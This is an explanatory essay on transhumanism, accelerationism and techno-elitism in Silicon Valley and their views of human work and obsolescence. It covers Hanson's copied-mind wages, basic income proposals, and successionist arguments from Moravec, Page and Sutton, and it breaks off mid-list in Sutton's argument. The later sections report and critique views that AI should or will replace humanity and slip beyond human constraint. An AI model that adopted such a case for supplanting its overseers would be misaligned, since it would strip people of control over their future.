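# Transhumanism, Accelerationism and Techno-Elitism in Silicon Valley, and Their Views on Human Work and Obsolescence

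## What the three currents are and what obsolescence means

Transhumanism, accelerationism and techno-elitism are three currents of thought in the technology industry whose followers have views on what should become of people once machines can do what they do. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Accelerationists want technological and capitalist change to go faster. Techno-elitists want technically or cognitively exceptional people to have more power, or to be free of democratic control. All three are older than the present boom in artificial intelligence (AI), but the boom has made their disagreements practical, because companies now sell systems that do work people are paid to do.

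### The three currents

The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" for the belief that the human species could transcend itself as a whole. In *Transhumanism* (1957; 2015 reprint), he pictured "man remaining man" while developing capacities that most people never use. His methods, mild by later standards, were education, more beautiful towns, a population policy and techniques of spiritual development. The philosopher Max More coined the word independently and gave it its present meaning in 1990. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, by More, explains that humanists rely on education and culture to improve people, while transhumanists would also apply technology to the body and brain until people become posthuman. Posthumans would no longer suffer disease, ageing or inevitable death, and would think far better than anyone now alive. More departs from Huxley in denying that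 human nature has "any claim on our allegiance". According to *Silicon Valley-isms*, a glossary from the University of Southern California, More and two fellow philosophy PhDs started the movement's first newsletter, email list and annual conference there in the 1990s. Its members were known as Extropians.

Accelerationists disagree among themselves about almost everything except speed. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary course might be to push the tendencies of capitalism further, where others on the left wanted to withdraw from the world market. Nick Land, a British philosopher, took up the idea in the 1990s and came to celebrate capitalism itself; left-wing writers of the 2010s hoped instead to take over its technology and move past it. The branch that matters most in the technology industry is effective accelerationism (e/acc),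 a movement against limits on AI development. A pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced it on Twitter in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen adopted the label too. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and wants a spiral of growth that never stops. The USC glossary, by contrast, has accelerationists seeking radical transformation or rupture. (Far-right extremists who hope to bring on social collapse through violence use the same word for a quite different programme.)

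The term "techno-elitist" describes a position, and few people apply it to themselves. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, stated one version of the position bluntly in the 2009 Cato Unbound essay *The Education of a Libertarian*: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He proposed escaping politics through the internet, outer space and settlements on the ocean. After readers objected to a remark about women's votes, he added that no class of people should lose the vote, but that voting was unlikely to make things better. Thiel wanted to be free of majority rule, but the essay does not make the stronger proposal of putting engineers or entrepreneurs in charge of everyone else.

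### Shared people, conflicting doctrines

Some of the same people appear in more than one current. Thiel's 2009 essay also rejects the idea that everyone must die, which is a transhumanist theme. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), the philosopher Émile Torres, a severe critic of all these movements, quotes a newspaper interview with Thiel. In it, Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should endure, said yes, and then wished that people could change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. According to the diyhpl.us transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos, whose real name is Guillaume Verdon, recalled having a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" before e/acc existed. 404 Media noted that Andreessen's manifesto links to two of e/acc's anonymous leaders. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*,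 a veteran of the Extropian mailing lists says e/acc includes everything the lists used to discuss, from mind uploading to settling space.

Funding also connects some of these projects. Reason's *'We Are in a Surprisingly Libertarian Moment'* mentions that Thiel gave money to the Seasteading Institute, which explores autonomous communities at sea. This is one donor backing the kind of escape he recommends, which is well short of a shared pool of money.

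The currents can clash on doctrine. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology as the carrier of intelligence, "in contrast to transhumanism", and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the earth was at the centre of the universe. They overstate the contrast, since most transhumanists, by More's account, already think that a mind could run on something other than a brain. The real difference seems to be that More wants people to reshape themselves, while Jezos and bayeslord want intelligence to spread and show little concern for whether anyone now alive is part of that future.

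Techno-elitists disagree with both transhumanists and accelerationists. The Principles of Extropy, a transhumanist statement first published in 1990, came to include an "open society" principle that opposes authoritarian control and unnecessary hierarchy, though More concedes that some transhumanists might drop it. Jezos and bayeslord argue that top-down control by technocrats must fail because no controller can observe or model a chaotic economy well enough to steer it, which is also an argument against handing government to engineers. Yet they welcome "network states", which would set their own rules and compete for members and capital, an idea close to the ocean settlements Thiel wanted. They also ask readers to follow the "will of the universe", whereas Thiel warned against imagining that technology has a will of its own.

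### Four claims about obsolescence

Public debate about human obsolescence mixes four claims: that machines will take over many tasks, that people will no longer be able to earn a living by working, that people will lose control of events, and that humanity will be replaced. Each requires different evidence, and a person can believe one without believing the others.

Task automation is the mildest form of obsolescence, since a machine can take over some of the tasks in a job without eliminating the job. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told would-be founders in July 2026 that "many tasks will be automated away", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune. Huang's stock example is the radiologist, whose task is reading scans and whose job is to guide patients and relieve suffering. In The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*, he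 says that the number of radiologists has risen by about 20 per cent, but grants that machines will probably take over much call-centre work. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that Huang finds fears of mass unemployment and human extinction absurd, and that critics wonder how much Nvidia's interests influence his optimism.

Economic obsolescence is the condition of people whose work no longer earns enough to live on, however skilled and willing they are. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all labour. In *Life after work*, they say they think full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence. They also expect most people to be far richer than today, because income can come from investments, property and government payments. Economic obsolescence therefore need not mean poverty, but whether it does depends on who owns the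 machines and who receives the government payments.

Loss of control concerns power, not income. People could live in luxury on machine labour but have no say in how anything runs, or they could lose their jobs and still govern themselves. They might also give up control without being forced to. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) discusses the "AI 2040" scenario, in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AI systems, which then build a utopia for them. Torres opposes the idea and thinks most people would refuse.

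Replacement means that something else takes humanity's place. People might turn themselves into posthumans, or AI systems built from scratch might displace them. Torres (2026) insists on this distinction in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, concerns only the AI systems. Some people hope that posthumans and ordinary humans would live side by side. Torres calls that implausible, arguing that ordinary humans would use up resources and contribute nothing that posthumans needed. This is Torres's forecast, and those who hope for coexistence do not share it.

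Andreessen accepts the claim about tasks and rejects the rest. He writes in his manifesto that technology continually frees people for more valuable things, and he describes AI as a universal problem solver. But he also argues that technology increases the need for human work, that people "will always be the masters of technology", and that the human population could grow to 50 billion or more. These views are consistent with one another, though he may be wrong about any of them.

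### Predicting, accepting and wanting

People may also predict, accept or want the outcome each claim describes. Predicting it means thinking it likely. Accepting it means finding it tolerable, or at least not worth resisting. Wanting it means preferring it to the alternatives, and perhaps working for it.

Torres predicts that ordinary humans would die out in a world run by posthumans, and campaigns against such a world. *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on the website GreaterWrong, expresses sympathy for someone who thinks the end of humanity is inevitable and takes comfort in AI carrying on. It objects to successionists who say that people should choose that end and be happy about it. Torres, the person who takes comfort and the successionists may all make the same forecast, but they respond to it differently.

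Predicting obsolescence and wanting it are easier to confuse when the subject is work, because the people who make the forecast are often building the machines. Barnett and colleagues call the automation of all human labour inevitable and also say they aim to bring it about as soon as possible. Evidence about wages and machines could support the prediction but could not show that the outcome is desirable, and that question is easy to skip once the outcome is called inevitable. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht finds a similar range of views among leading AI developers and thinkers. Some advocate displacing workers entirely, while others would keep human work as a small part of the economy, closer to welfare than to trade. Leicht thinks full automation is still some way off.

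Sometimes a speaker clearly approves of a future without making clear what it would involve. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. Torres records that many readers, among them Dean Ball of OpenAI, took Musk to be welcoming humanity's replacement. Musk was certainly expressing approval, but he didn't say whether people would still be around, or in charge, after the handover.

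### Labour share, full automation and AGI

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for working. The rest goes to owners of assets such as shares, land and machines. Suppose a country earns 100 and pays 60 of it for work, a labour share of 60 per cent. If machines triple its income to 300 while the labour share halves to 30 per cent, workers receive 90. Pay can therefore rise while the labour share falls. Total pay shrinks only if the share falls faster than income grows, and work stops supporting people only when their pay no longer covers the cost of living. Some forecasters think the human labour share could eventually reach zero. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this and lists jobs expected to last even after AI can outperform people at all cognitive and physical labour ("TAI" stands for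 transformative AI).

Full automation means that machines can do every paid task better or more cheaply than people. The definition does not specify what people would then earn. Barnett and colleagues expect wages to collapse, while Andreessen holds that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary between companies and researchers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Neither amounts to full automation, because an AI that could do the work of any lawyer or programmer would still need a capable body to mend a roof. The forecast in *Life after work* relies on robots as well as digital workers.

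### Silicon Valley and the wider AI community

In debates about these ideas, "Silicon Valley" refers more to a group of people than to a place in California. The group includes technology founders, their investors, the leaders of AI laboratories such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the writers these people read. The AI community as a whole is much larger, and includes researchers and engineers around the world who study, build and apply AI, most of whom have never written or signed a manifesto.

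An idea may be common among investors and rare among engineers. Torres calls the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies from transhumanism to longtermism. Even if that is right about the founders and the writers they read, it is weak evidence of what a machine-learning engineer in Seoul or Toronto believes.

### Timeline, 1957 to 2026

| Date | Text or event | Current |
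|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Huxley publishes "Transhumanism" in the book *New Bottles for New Wine* | Transhumanism |
| 1972 | Deleuze and Guattari publish *Anti-Oedipus* | Accelerationism (precursor) |
| 1990 | More publishes "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy"; the first Principles of Extropy appear | Transhumanism |
| 1990s | Land and colleagues at the University of Warwick form the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit | Accelerationism |
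| April 2009 | Thiel publishes "The Education of a Libertarian" | Techno-elitism |
| 2010 | The critic Benjamin Noys popularises the word "accelerationism" in *The Persistence of the Negative* | Accelerationism |
| 2013 | Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek publish a left-wing accelerationist manifesto | Accelerationism |
| May 2022 | Beff Jezos announces e/acc on Twitter | Accelerationism |
| July 2022 | Beff Jezos and bayeslord publish their notes on e/acc's principles | Accelerationism |
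| October 2023 | Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" | Accelerationism |
| October 2025 | Barnett and colleagues publish "Life after work" | Full automation, across the currents |
| October 2026 | Musk posts about the "biological bootloader" | Successionism, on many readings |

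## Transhumanists who would enhance people to keep up with machines

Transhumanists who expect machines to outthink people usually propose enhancing people, by methods ranging from drugs and implants to copying a mind into software. The movement did not begin with the idea of competing with machines, which does not appear in its first text.

### From Huxley to the World Transhumanist Association

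In his 1957 essay, Huxley argued that evolution had made humanity "managing director of the biggest business of all", whether it wanted the job or not, and that it should begin by finding out what people were capable of. He called human life so far "a wretched makeshift". He worried about wasted talent and measured people against what they might have become. He did not compare them with machines or mention computers or automation.

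The fear of being left behind by machines came later. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that shortly after that "the human era will be ended".

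Max More turned these scattered ideas into a movement. He had moved to California from Britain and changed his name from O'Connor to remind himself to keep improving. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy*, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. "Extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy, stood for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The Observer (1995) found a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, some of them sharing a cramped apartment in Culver City. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel calls their outlook a mix of Ayn Rand's hostility to the state and Nietzsche's contempt for ordinary morality, held together by an interest in future technology.

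In his 1990 definition, More wanted intelligent life to evolve faster and "beyond its currently human form". In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) described humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". People would evolve alongside their machines and eventually build them into themselves, "in a posthuman synthesis". On this view, people don't need to outpace technology because they will merge with it.

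The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted a movement that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that academics could respect, without what some critics saw as the cultishness of earlier gatherings. In its founding declaration, members asked for wide personal choice over enhancement and professed concern for the well-being of all sentient beings, including any future "artificial intellects". By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It later changed its name to Humanity+.

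### Extending, merging and uploading

Transhumanists who see enhancement as an answer to obsolescence start from the premise that thinking is a physical process, so engineers can reproduce and improve it. Machines improve within years, while the human brain has barely changed in thousands of years. Unless human minds improve too, people will fall behind at every task that depends on intelligence. These transhumanists conclude that people should improve their own minds by the same means that improve the machines.

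The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known forecast of this kind. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that by 2045 people would have merged with machine intelligence far greater than their own. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will link people's thoughts to computers in the cloud. In his view, a person with such a link would not compete with AI, because the AI would be part of that person. Kurzweil relies on exponential trends in computing, which are useful for predicting progress in machines but are very little evidence of how soon anyone could safely connect a living brain to one. Max More argues that transhumanists share a direction and some values but need not accept anyone's timetable.

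*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) calls Elon Musk a "staunch believer" that humans will one day merge with machines. Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016, and the next year he warned that people might have to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant. He reasons that people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly, through speech and fingers, so a direct connection to the brain would let them work with computers at closer to a computer's pace. The first person to receive a Neuralink implant, in January 2024, was paralysed and used it to move a cursor by thought. This was a medical achievement, but it is weak evidence that an implant could keep a healthy worker competitive, because it restored an ability that most people already have, and a worker with a faster connection would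 still have to think of what to send.

A deeper difficulty with merging is that it protects a person's livelihood only while the brain contributes something the machine lacks. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) identified this early, in *If Uploads Come First*. He imagined people wrapped in computer aids of every kind and argued that they would still need to work as long as output fell substantially when the human was taken away. But if people owned loyal AI systems as able as themselves, there would be "hardly any point in working, unless for the pleasure of it". A merged worker whose brain contributed nothing would cost more than the machine alone and produce no more.

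Uploading avoids this problem by leaving the biological brain behind. Bostrom suggests that technicians could scan a brain in great detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under a microscope. From the scan they would reconstruct the network of neurons, add computational models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. The resulting mind could live in a robot body or a virtual world.

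Transhumanists and their critics disagree about whether the upload would be the same person. According to More, most transhumanists are functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does. On that view, the same personality might persist if synthetic parts that worked the same way gradually replaced someone's neurons. Torres objects that software can be duplicated, so one copy of you could be in France and another in China. You would then be in two places at once, which Torres considers incoherent. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres quotes, thinks uploading would be an elaborate form of suicide. Sam Altman evidently disagrees, since he has signed up with a start-up called Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading. If Torres and Pigliucci are right, uploading would not save anyone from obsolescence, and each upload would be a new competitor with the dead person's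 skills.

### Hanson's economics of copied minds

Hanson's argument about wages holds whichever side is right about identity, because an employer needs only a copy that behaves like the original. He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch would be very hard, and that engineers would learn to copy a brain before they understood it, much as a programmer can move software to a new computer without knowing how the software works. Uploads could do valuable work, so investors would pay to create them.

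Uploads would change the labour market because they can be copied. A human worker takes two decades to raise and train, but a copied upload starts as an adult with a profession, so the supply of such workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them. Hanson gives the example of an upload who is a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, or to lend the copy the money for its hardware. She might agree if she thought the copy could earn enough, after repaying any loan, for its life to be worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, but each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay, so the copying stops only when pay has fallen to the least she will accept on a copy's behalf.

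Even if most uploads refused to make copies of themselves, a few who agreed, and who could not effectively conspire to keep their pay high, would be enough to lower wages for everyone in the trade. Lawyers who insisted on higher pay would lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers rose. If no upload had the right training, one could borrow money to learn the trade and then make copies of itself.

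Hanson expected selection to push wages lower still. The uploads who multiplied would be able people who valued life even when it was hard, and lenders would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay. Within a few rounds of copying, their attitudes would become the norm. Hanson expected them to give up any comfort that didn't make them productive enough to cover its cost, but not to become as poor as possible, since misery makes people less productive.

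He later developed the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which "em" is short for a brain emulation. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans* he breaks the wage for a given job down into its parts:

wage = cost of the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + a small extra payoff

The extra payoff is the amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The total is so low because many copies can share the cost of training. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hardware costs $1,000 a year and training one lawyer costs $50,000 for each year of the career that follows. A lone lawyer must earn at least $51,000 a year to cover both. If 10,000 copies share the training, it costs $5 a year each, and the minimum falls to $1,005. Such wages could keep an em running, but they are far below what a human needs for food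 and housing. Hanson grants that minimum wage laws could force wages up.

Ordinary people's wages would fall too. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. In the long run he expected ordinary humans to live on what they owned. Total wealth would rise even as wages fell, and people with shares in property, companies and loans to uploads would collect part of the gain and could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". In 1994 he advised readers to spread their savings widely, look for ways to trade a fraction of their future wages for other assets, and otherwise save more.

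This future would be comfortable for people who own things, but Hanson says that before the transition most wealth would consist of people's ability to work, which uploads would make nearly worthless. In his example, everyone comes out ahead only if most people hold about the same mix of assets. He also foresaw that many would fail to diversify and would then ask politicians to fix the mistake. In that case, he preferred taxing uploads and their copies to banning them, with the money going to those who had lost out. In a footnote, he admitted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

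The plan also depends on billions of poor uploads continuing to repay their loans. When asked why the uploads would not seize everything, Hanson replied that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, and that groups who live and trade together rarely revolt. He therefore wanted uploads to live among ordinary humans with full access to the same institutions, and warned against treating them as property. His comparison is weakened by the fact that short people are not all working at subsistence wages to pay interest to tall people.

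Hanson and a fellow economist writing at Econlib later agreed on the outcome but described it differently. Hanson stressed that most creatures recognisably descended from us would live near subsistence. The other economist saw this as good news for humans, who would go on consuming far more than they needed while very many machines earned just enough to keep going. They differed over who counts as "us". If the ems are people, the outcome the Econlib writer describes as leisure for humanity includes mass poverty.

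Hanson's expected order of events now looks wrong, because companies sell AI systems that do skilled work and nobody has uploaded a human being. His argument about copying still applies, since any worker made of software can be copied. He also gave the same financial advice to readers who expected AI to come first. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a separate model of his, in which machines raise the value of human labour when they get better at jobs they already do, and reduce the need for it when they take over new ones. The first effect is stronger at the beginning, so wages rise. Later the second can become stronger, and wages may then fall as fast as the price of computers.

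### Basic income and the problem of purpose

Other transhumanists did not want people's survival to depend on their investments. More recalls that many and perhaps most transhumanists of the 1990s were broadly libertarian, and that liberal democrats had become just as prominent by the time he wrote. James Hughes, a sociologist who became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, gave this second group a programme, which he called democratic transhumanism. Governments would test enhancements for safety and make sure everyone could have them, and individuals would keep control of their own bodies.

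In *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, Hughes (2003) forecast a jobless future and argued that only a guaranteed basic income could secure economic growth, innovation and social welfare together. He began with a 1964 letter to President Lyndon Johnson from 34 left-wing intellectuals, including the chemist Linus Pauling, about three revolutions then under way. In 2014 Hughes expected job protection to fail because rules that preserve jobs raise costs and make firms less competitive, so voters and treasuries eventually give up on them. He still wanted some control over how quickly machines replaced paid workers, combined with a basic income that would replace unemployment insurance, disability benefits and Social Security. Taxation and public ownership of wealth would fund it. He discussed the subject again in an interview with Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda Etxebarria (2024), *Technological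 progress, unemployment and universal basic income*.

Hanson and Hughes expect people to live on the output of machines, but they differ over what entitles people to it. Hanson relies mainly on private property, with redistribution as a fallback. Hughes wants every citizen to have a claim, including those who never owned a share. His approach depends less on the foresight of individuals and more on that of governments.

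Joanna Bryson, who teaches the governance of AI at the Hertie School, suggests in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025) that transhumanists and accelerationists may like basic income because they think most people's endeavours are not worth anything, so handing out money seems the kindest thing to do. This guess about motives is hard to test, and it fits Hughes poorly, since he also wants to give everyone the means to become more capable. Her other point, that whoever pays can "just cut off the spigot", is stronger. Public ownership of wealth might make the payments harder to stop than a tax on a few large companies would, but people without bargaining power at work would still depend on the good faith of whoever governed.

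People with a secure income also have to work out what to do with themselves. Bostrom takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" with mature technology and good government. People there could still exercise, shop, study and bring up children without paid work. It would be a greater change than losing paid work if effort had no practical use in those activities either. A drug would keep people as fit as running does, and a machine would choose their furniture better than they could and might treat their children more patiently.

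Bostrom thinks much of value would survive. People could have intense pleasure and rich experiences, and could do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. Traditions and promises to other people would give them further reasons to act, since some of these can be honoured only in person. People could even remove boredom from their own minds, so he also asks whether a life could be objectively boring if the person living it never felt bored. His list is a good answer to someone who fears having nothing to do, but it is less help to someone who wants to be needed, because nobody else suffers when a person fails at an artificial purpose such as golf.

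### Inequality and the end of humanity

If enhancement costs money, the rich may buy it first and use it to get further ahead. Hughes proposes public provision. Bostrom distinguishes enhancements that mainly give people an advantage over others from those that also benefit others. Extra height is useful mostly because others lack it, so a society in which everyone grew taller would gain nothing. A stronger immune system helps the person who has it and also protects the people nearby. Bostrom would promote the second kind, in which he includes better thinking. In a labour market, though, better thinking is partly like height. A worker who pays for a sharper memory to win a job loses the advantage once rivals have paid for it too, even if customers benefit from their improved work.

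Hanson replied that delay would make uploading less equal. Hardware gets cheaper while politicians hesitate, so after a long delay the first few dozen people uploaded could be copied by the billion and fill almost every kind of job before anyone else was uploaded. His argument is a reason to hurry only if uploading is coming anyway, and he concedes that a small number of people might take most of the work.

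Other critics fear for a more basic kind of equality. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, holds that liberal democracy depends on an undefined essence that all humans share, which he calls "Factor X", and that enhancement might destroy this essence. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed treating inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. They predicted that posthumans would regard ordinary people as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might attack first. Bostrom replies that transhumanists would condemn such killing as firmly as anyone, and that better health, memory or longevity gives nobody a reason to kill. He was more worried about superintelligent machines, and wrote that building one without thorough risk analysis and safeguards could itself count as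 a crime against humanity.

More would reply to Fukuyama that moral standing never depended on species. Transhumanists typically give similar status to beings with similar awareness and personhood, whether humans, animals, cyborgs or machines. This principle protects an uploaded mind from being treated as a tool. But it covers only beings who are alike, so it is less clear what it offers an unenhanced human living among beings with far greater awareness.

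Some transhumanists partly accept the charge that enhancement would end humanity. More suggests in *From Human to Posthuman* that humanity's time is almost up, because people will transcend their humanity and not because they will destroy themselves. Torres calls the plan to replace biological people with digital ones "digital eugenics". The usual defence is that each person would choose freely, and the founders of the World Transhumanist Association wrote that freedom into their declaration. But the argument from obsolescence weakens this defence, because if people must enhance themselves to keep up, those who decline will be worse off. Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

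The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Peter Thiel in June 2025. According to Torres, Douthat remarked that many people in AI hoped to create a successor species or to merge mind and machine, and asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then that he didn't know, and twice began a sentence without finishing it. When Douthat commented on the long hesitation, Thiel said that the question contained many implicit questions. Douthat then asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel answered "Yes".

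Thiel said that changing one's clothes or sex organs was too modest and that "we want more transformation than that". Wright found his wish for a changed heart, mind and body incoherent, and heard in it a blend of transhumanism and Orthodox Christian theology. Thiel was clearer about mind uploading. He said "I'd rather have my body" and that he did not want "just a computer program that simulates me".

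Thiel's full answer suggests that he wants people to survive, though in a form so altered that others might not call it human. He sounds indifferent to human survival only if the hesitation is read alone. Torres thinks he wants a new species to rule the world, which goes well beyond the words quoted. But even Torres finds no sign that Thiel wants independent AI systems to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec was more willing to accept that in 1987, when he looked forward to machines that would call themselves our descendants.

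## Successionists who would let machines replace humanity

Moravec expected machines to replace humanity whether or not any people managed to join them. Transhumanists such as Kurzweil want humans to survive the change, however altered. Successionists can accept a future in which no humans survive, provided the minds that replace them are worth having.

### Moravec's retired humanity

Hans Moravec's forecast grew out of his work on robot vision at Carnegie Mellon University. Huxiu's Chinese profile *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展* (2026) explains that he estimated how many operations per second the neurons of the retina perform, then scaled the figure up to 10 trillion for the whole brain. He also worked out how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous hundred years, starting with clerks who used pen and paper. In *Mind Children* (1988), he extended this trend and concluded that machines would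 match the brain in about forty years. He predicted that they would then design better machines, take over the economy and inherit the earth and the stars. People would benefit for a while and then fade away, like elderly parents whose children have left home.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described what would happen to workers in the meantime. After earlier waves of automation, shorter hours and new jobs had eventually absorbed the people who lost work. He expected capable robots to break this pattern, because keeping everyone employed would require cutting the working day almost to nothing. For a time, he thought, nearly all humans might "work to amuse other humans" while robots ran the farms and factories. But entertainers and waiters depend on customers who earn money in farms and factories, and the robots replacing those workers would not be customers. Without those wages,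 he wrote, robots could in the extreme case fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

Shareholders would still have dividends to spend, but Moravec doubted that voters would tolerate a class of idle hereditary owners. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. His own plan used Social Security, the American state pension. The government would tax robot companies to fund pensions and gradually lower the retirement age until people retired at birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Blair that the payments would begin with the age groups that automation had shut out of work. Moravec liked the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". He thought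 people would adapt easily, and pointed to the citizens of Kuwait and other Gulf oil states, who seemed content to live on oil wealth while foreigners did the work.

In this plan, robots pay the taxes but cannot vote. Voters would use politics mainly to defend their pensions, and companies would have the law built into their software, in an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. People who wanted to become machines of unlimited power would have to give up their legal status as humans, their income and their vote, and leave Earth with a severance payment large enough to set up home in space. He saw some of the dangers. A community that taxed too heavily would drive its robot companies away, and companies competing for customers would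 learn to steer those customers "like adults redirecting toddlers".

Moravec expected the future to happen in space. Former humans and abandoned company divisions, which he called "Exes", would redesign themselves there as they liked, and the laws written into the companies would matter less with each revision. Any Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten and its materials reused. He repeated the forecast in a second book, *Robot* (1999), and The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) said that the idyllic retirement might start as early as 2050.

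He did not regard this as a catastrophe. "The robots will be a continuation of us," he told Wired in 1995, in an interview archived by Elon University, and he thought they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. The comparison is weak. Parents die of old age whether or not they have children, but humanity has no fixed lifespan. There are also still people in the world after children replace their parents.

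In 2026, aged 77 and seriously ill, Moravec gave another interview. According to Huxiu, he thought his forecast was roughly on schedule and still saw replacement as a natural change of generations, since no species lasts for ever, though he said it might end in an Oedipal conflict. He admitted one serious mistake, which was to expect that engineers would program advanced machines module by module. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, and he concluded that people would not be able to constrain them. This weakens his retirement plan more than his forecast, because the pensions depended on laws that programmers could write into the companies' software.

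### Page's charge of speciesism

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has never published a case for succession, and the main accounts of his view come from Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, who both disagreed with him. Tegmark heard Page and Musk argue at a party and described the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). He reports that Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people set digital minds free. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that such minds would not destroy everything people care about, and Page at times called him a "speciesist".

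Musk told the story again in a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said the quarrel was his reason for helping to start OpenAI. Neither witness is neutral, since Musk became Google's competitor and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute accepted $10 million from him in 2015, but they agree on the insult. An essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* sums up Page's position as "let the best minds win", though these are the essayist's words.

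Page's argument, reconstructed from these reports, runs as follows:

1. A being's moral importance depends on what its mind is like.
2. Its species, and whether it is made of carbon or silicon, are irrelevant.
3. Digital minds could equal or surpass human minds in every way that matters.
4. Therefore it is wrong to hold digital minds back in order to keep humans on top.

The term "speciesism" comes from the animal movement. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that similar interests deserve similar weight whoever has them. Under Singer's principle, it would be wrong for people to ignore the suffering of a conscious machine, and equally wrong for the machine or its makers to ignore the interests of eight billion humans, so the principle can't justify replacing them. Page's conclusion also requires either that better minds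 have a stronger claim to the future or that free digital minds would do people no harm. He seems to have believed the second, so he and Musk were arguing at least partly about a matter of fact.

### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He has made the most explicit argument that succession will happen. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave it in four steps:

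1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on from human-level intelligence to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. Therefore power will pass to AI, or to humans augmented by AI.

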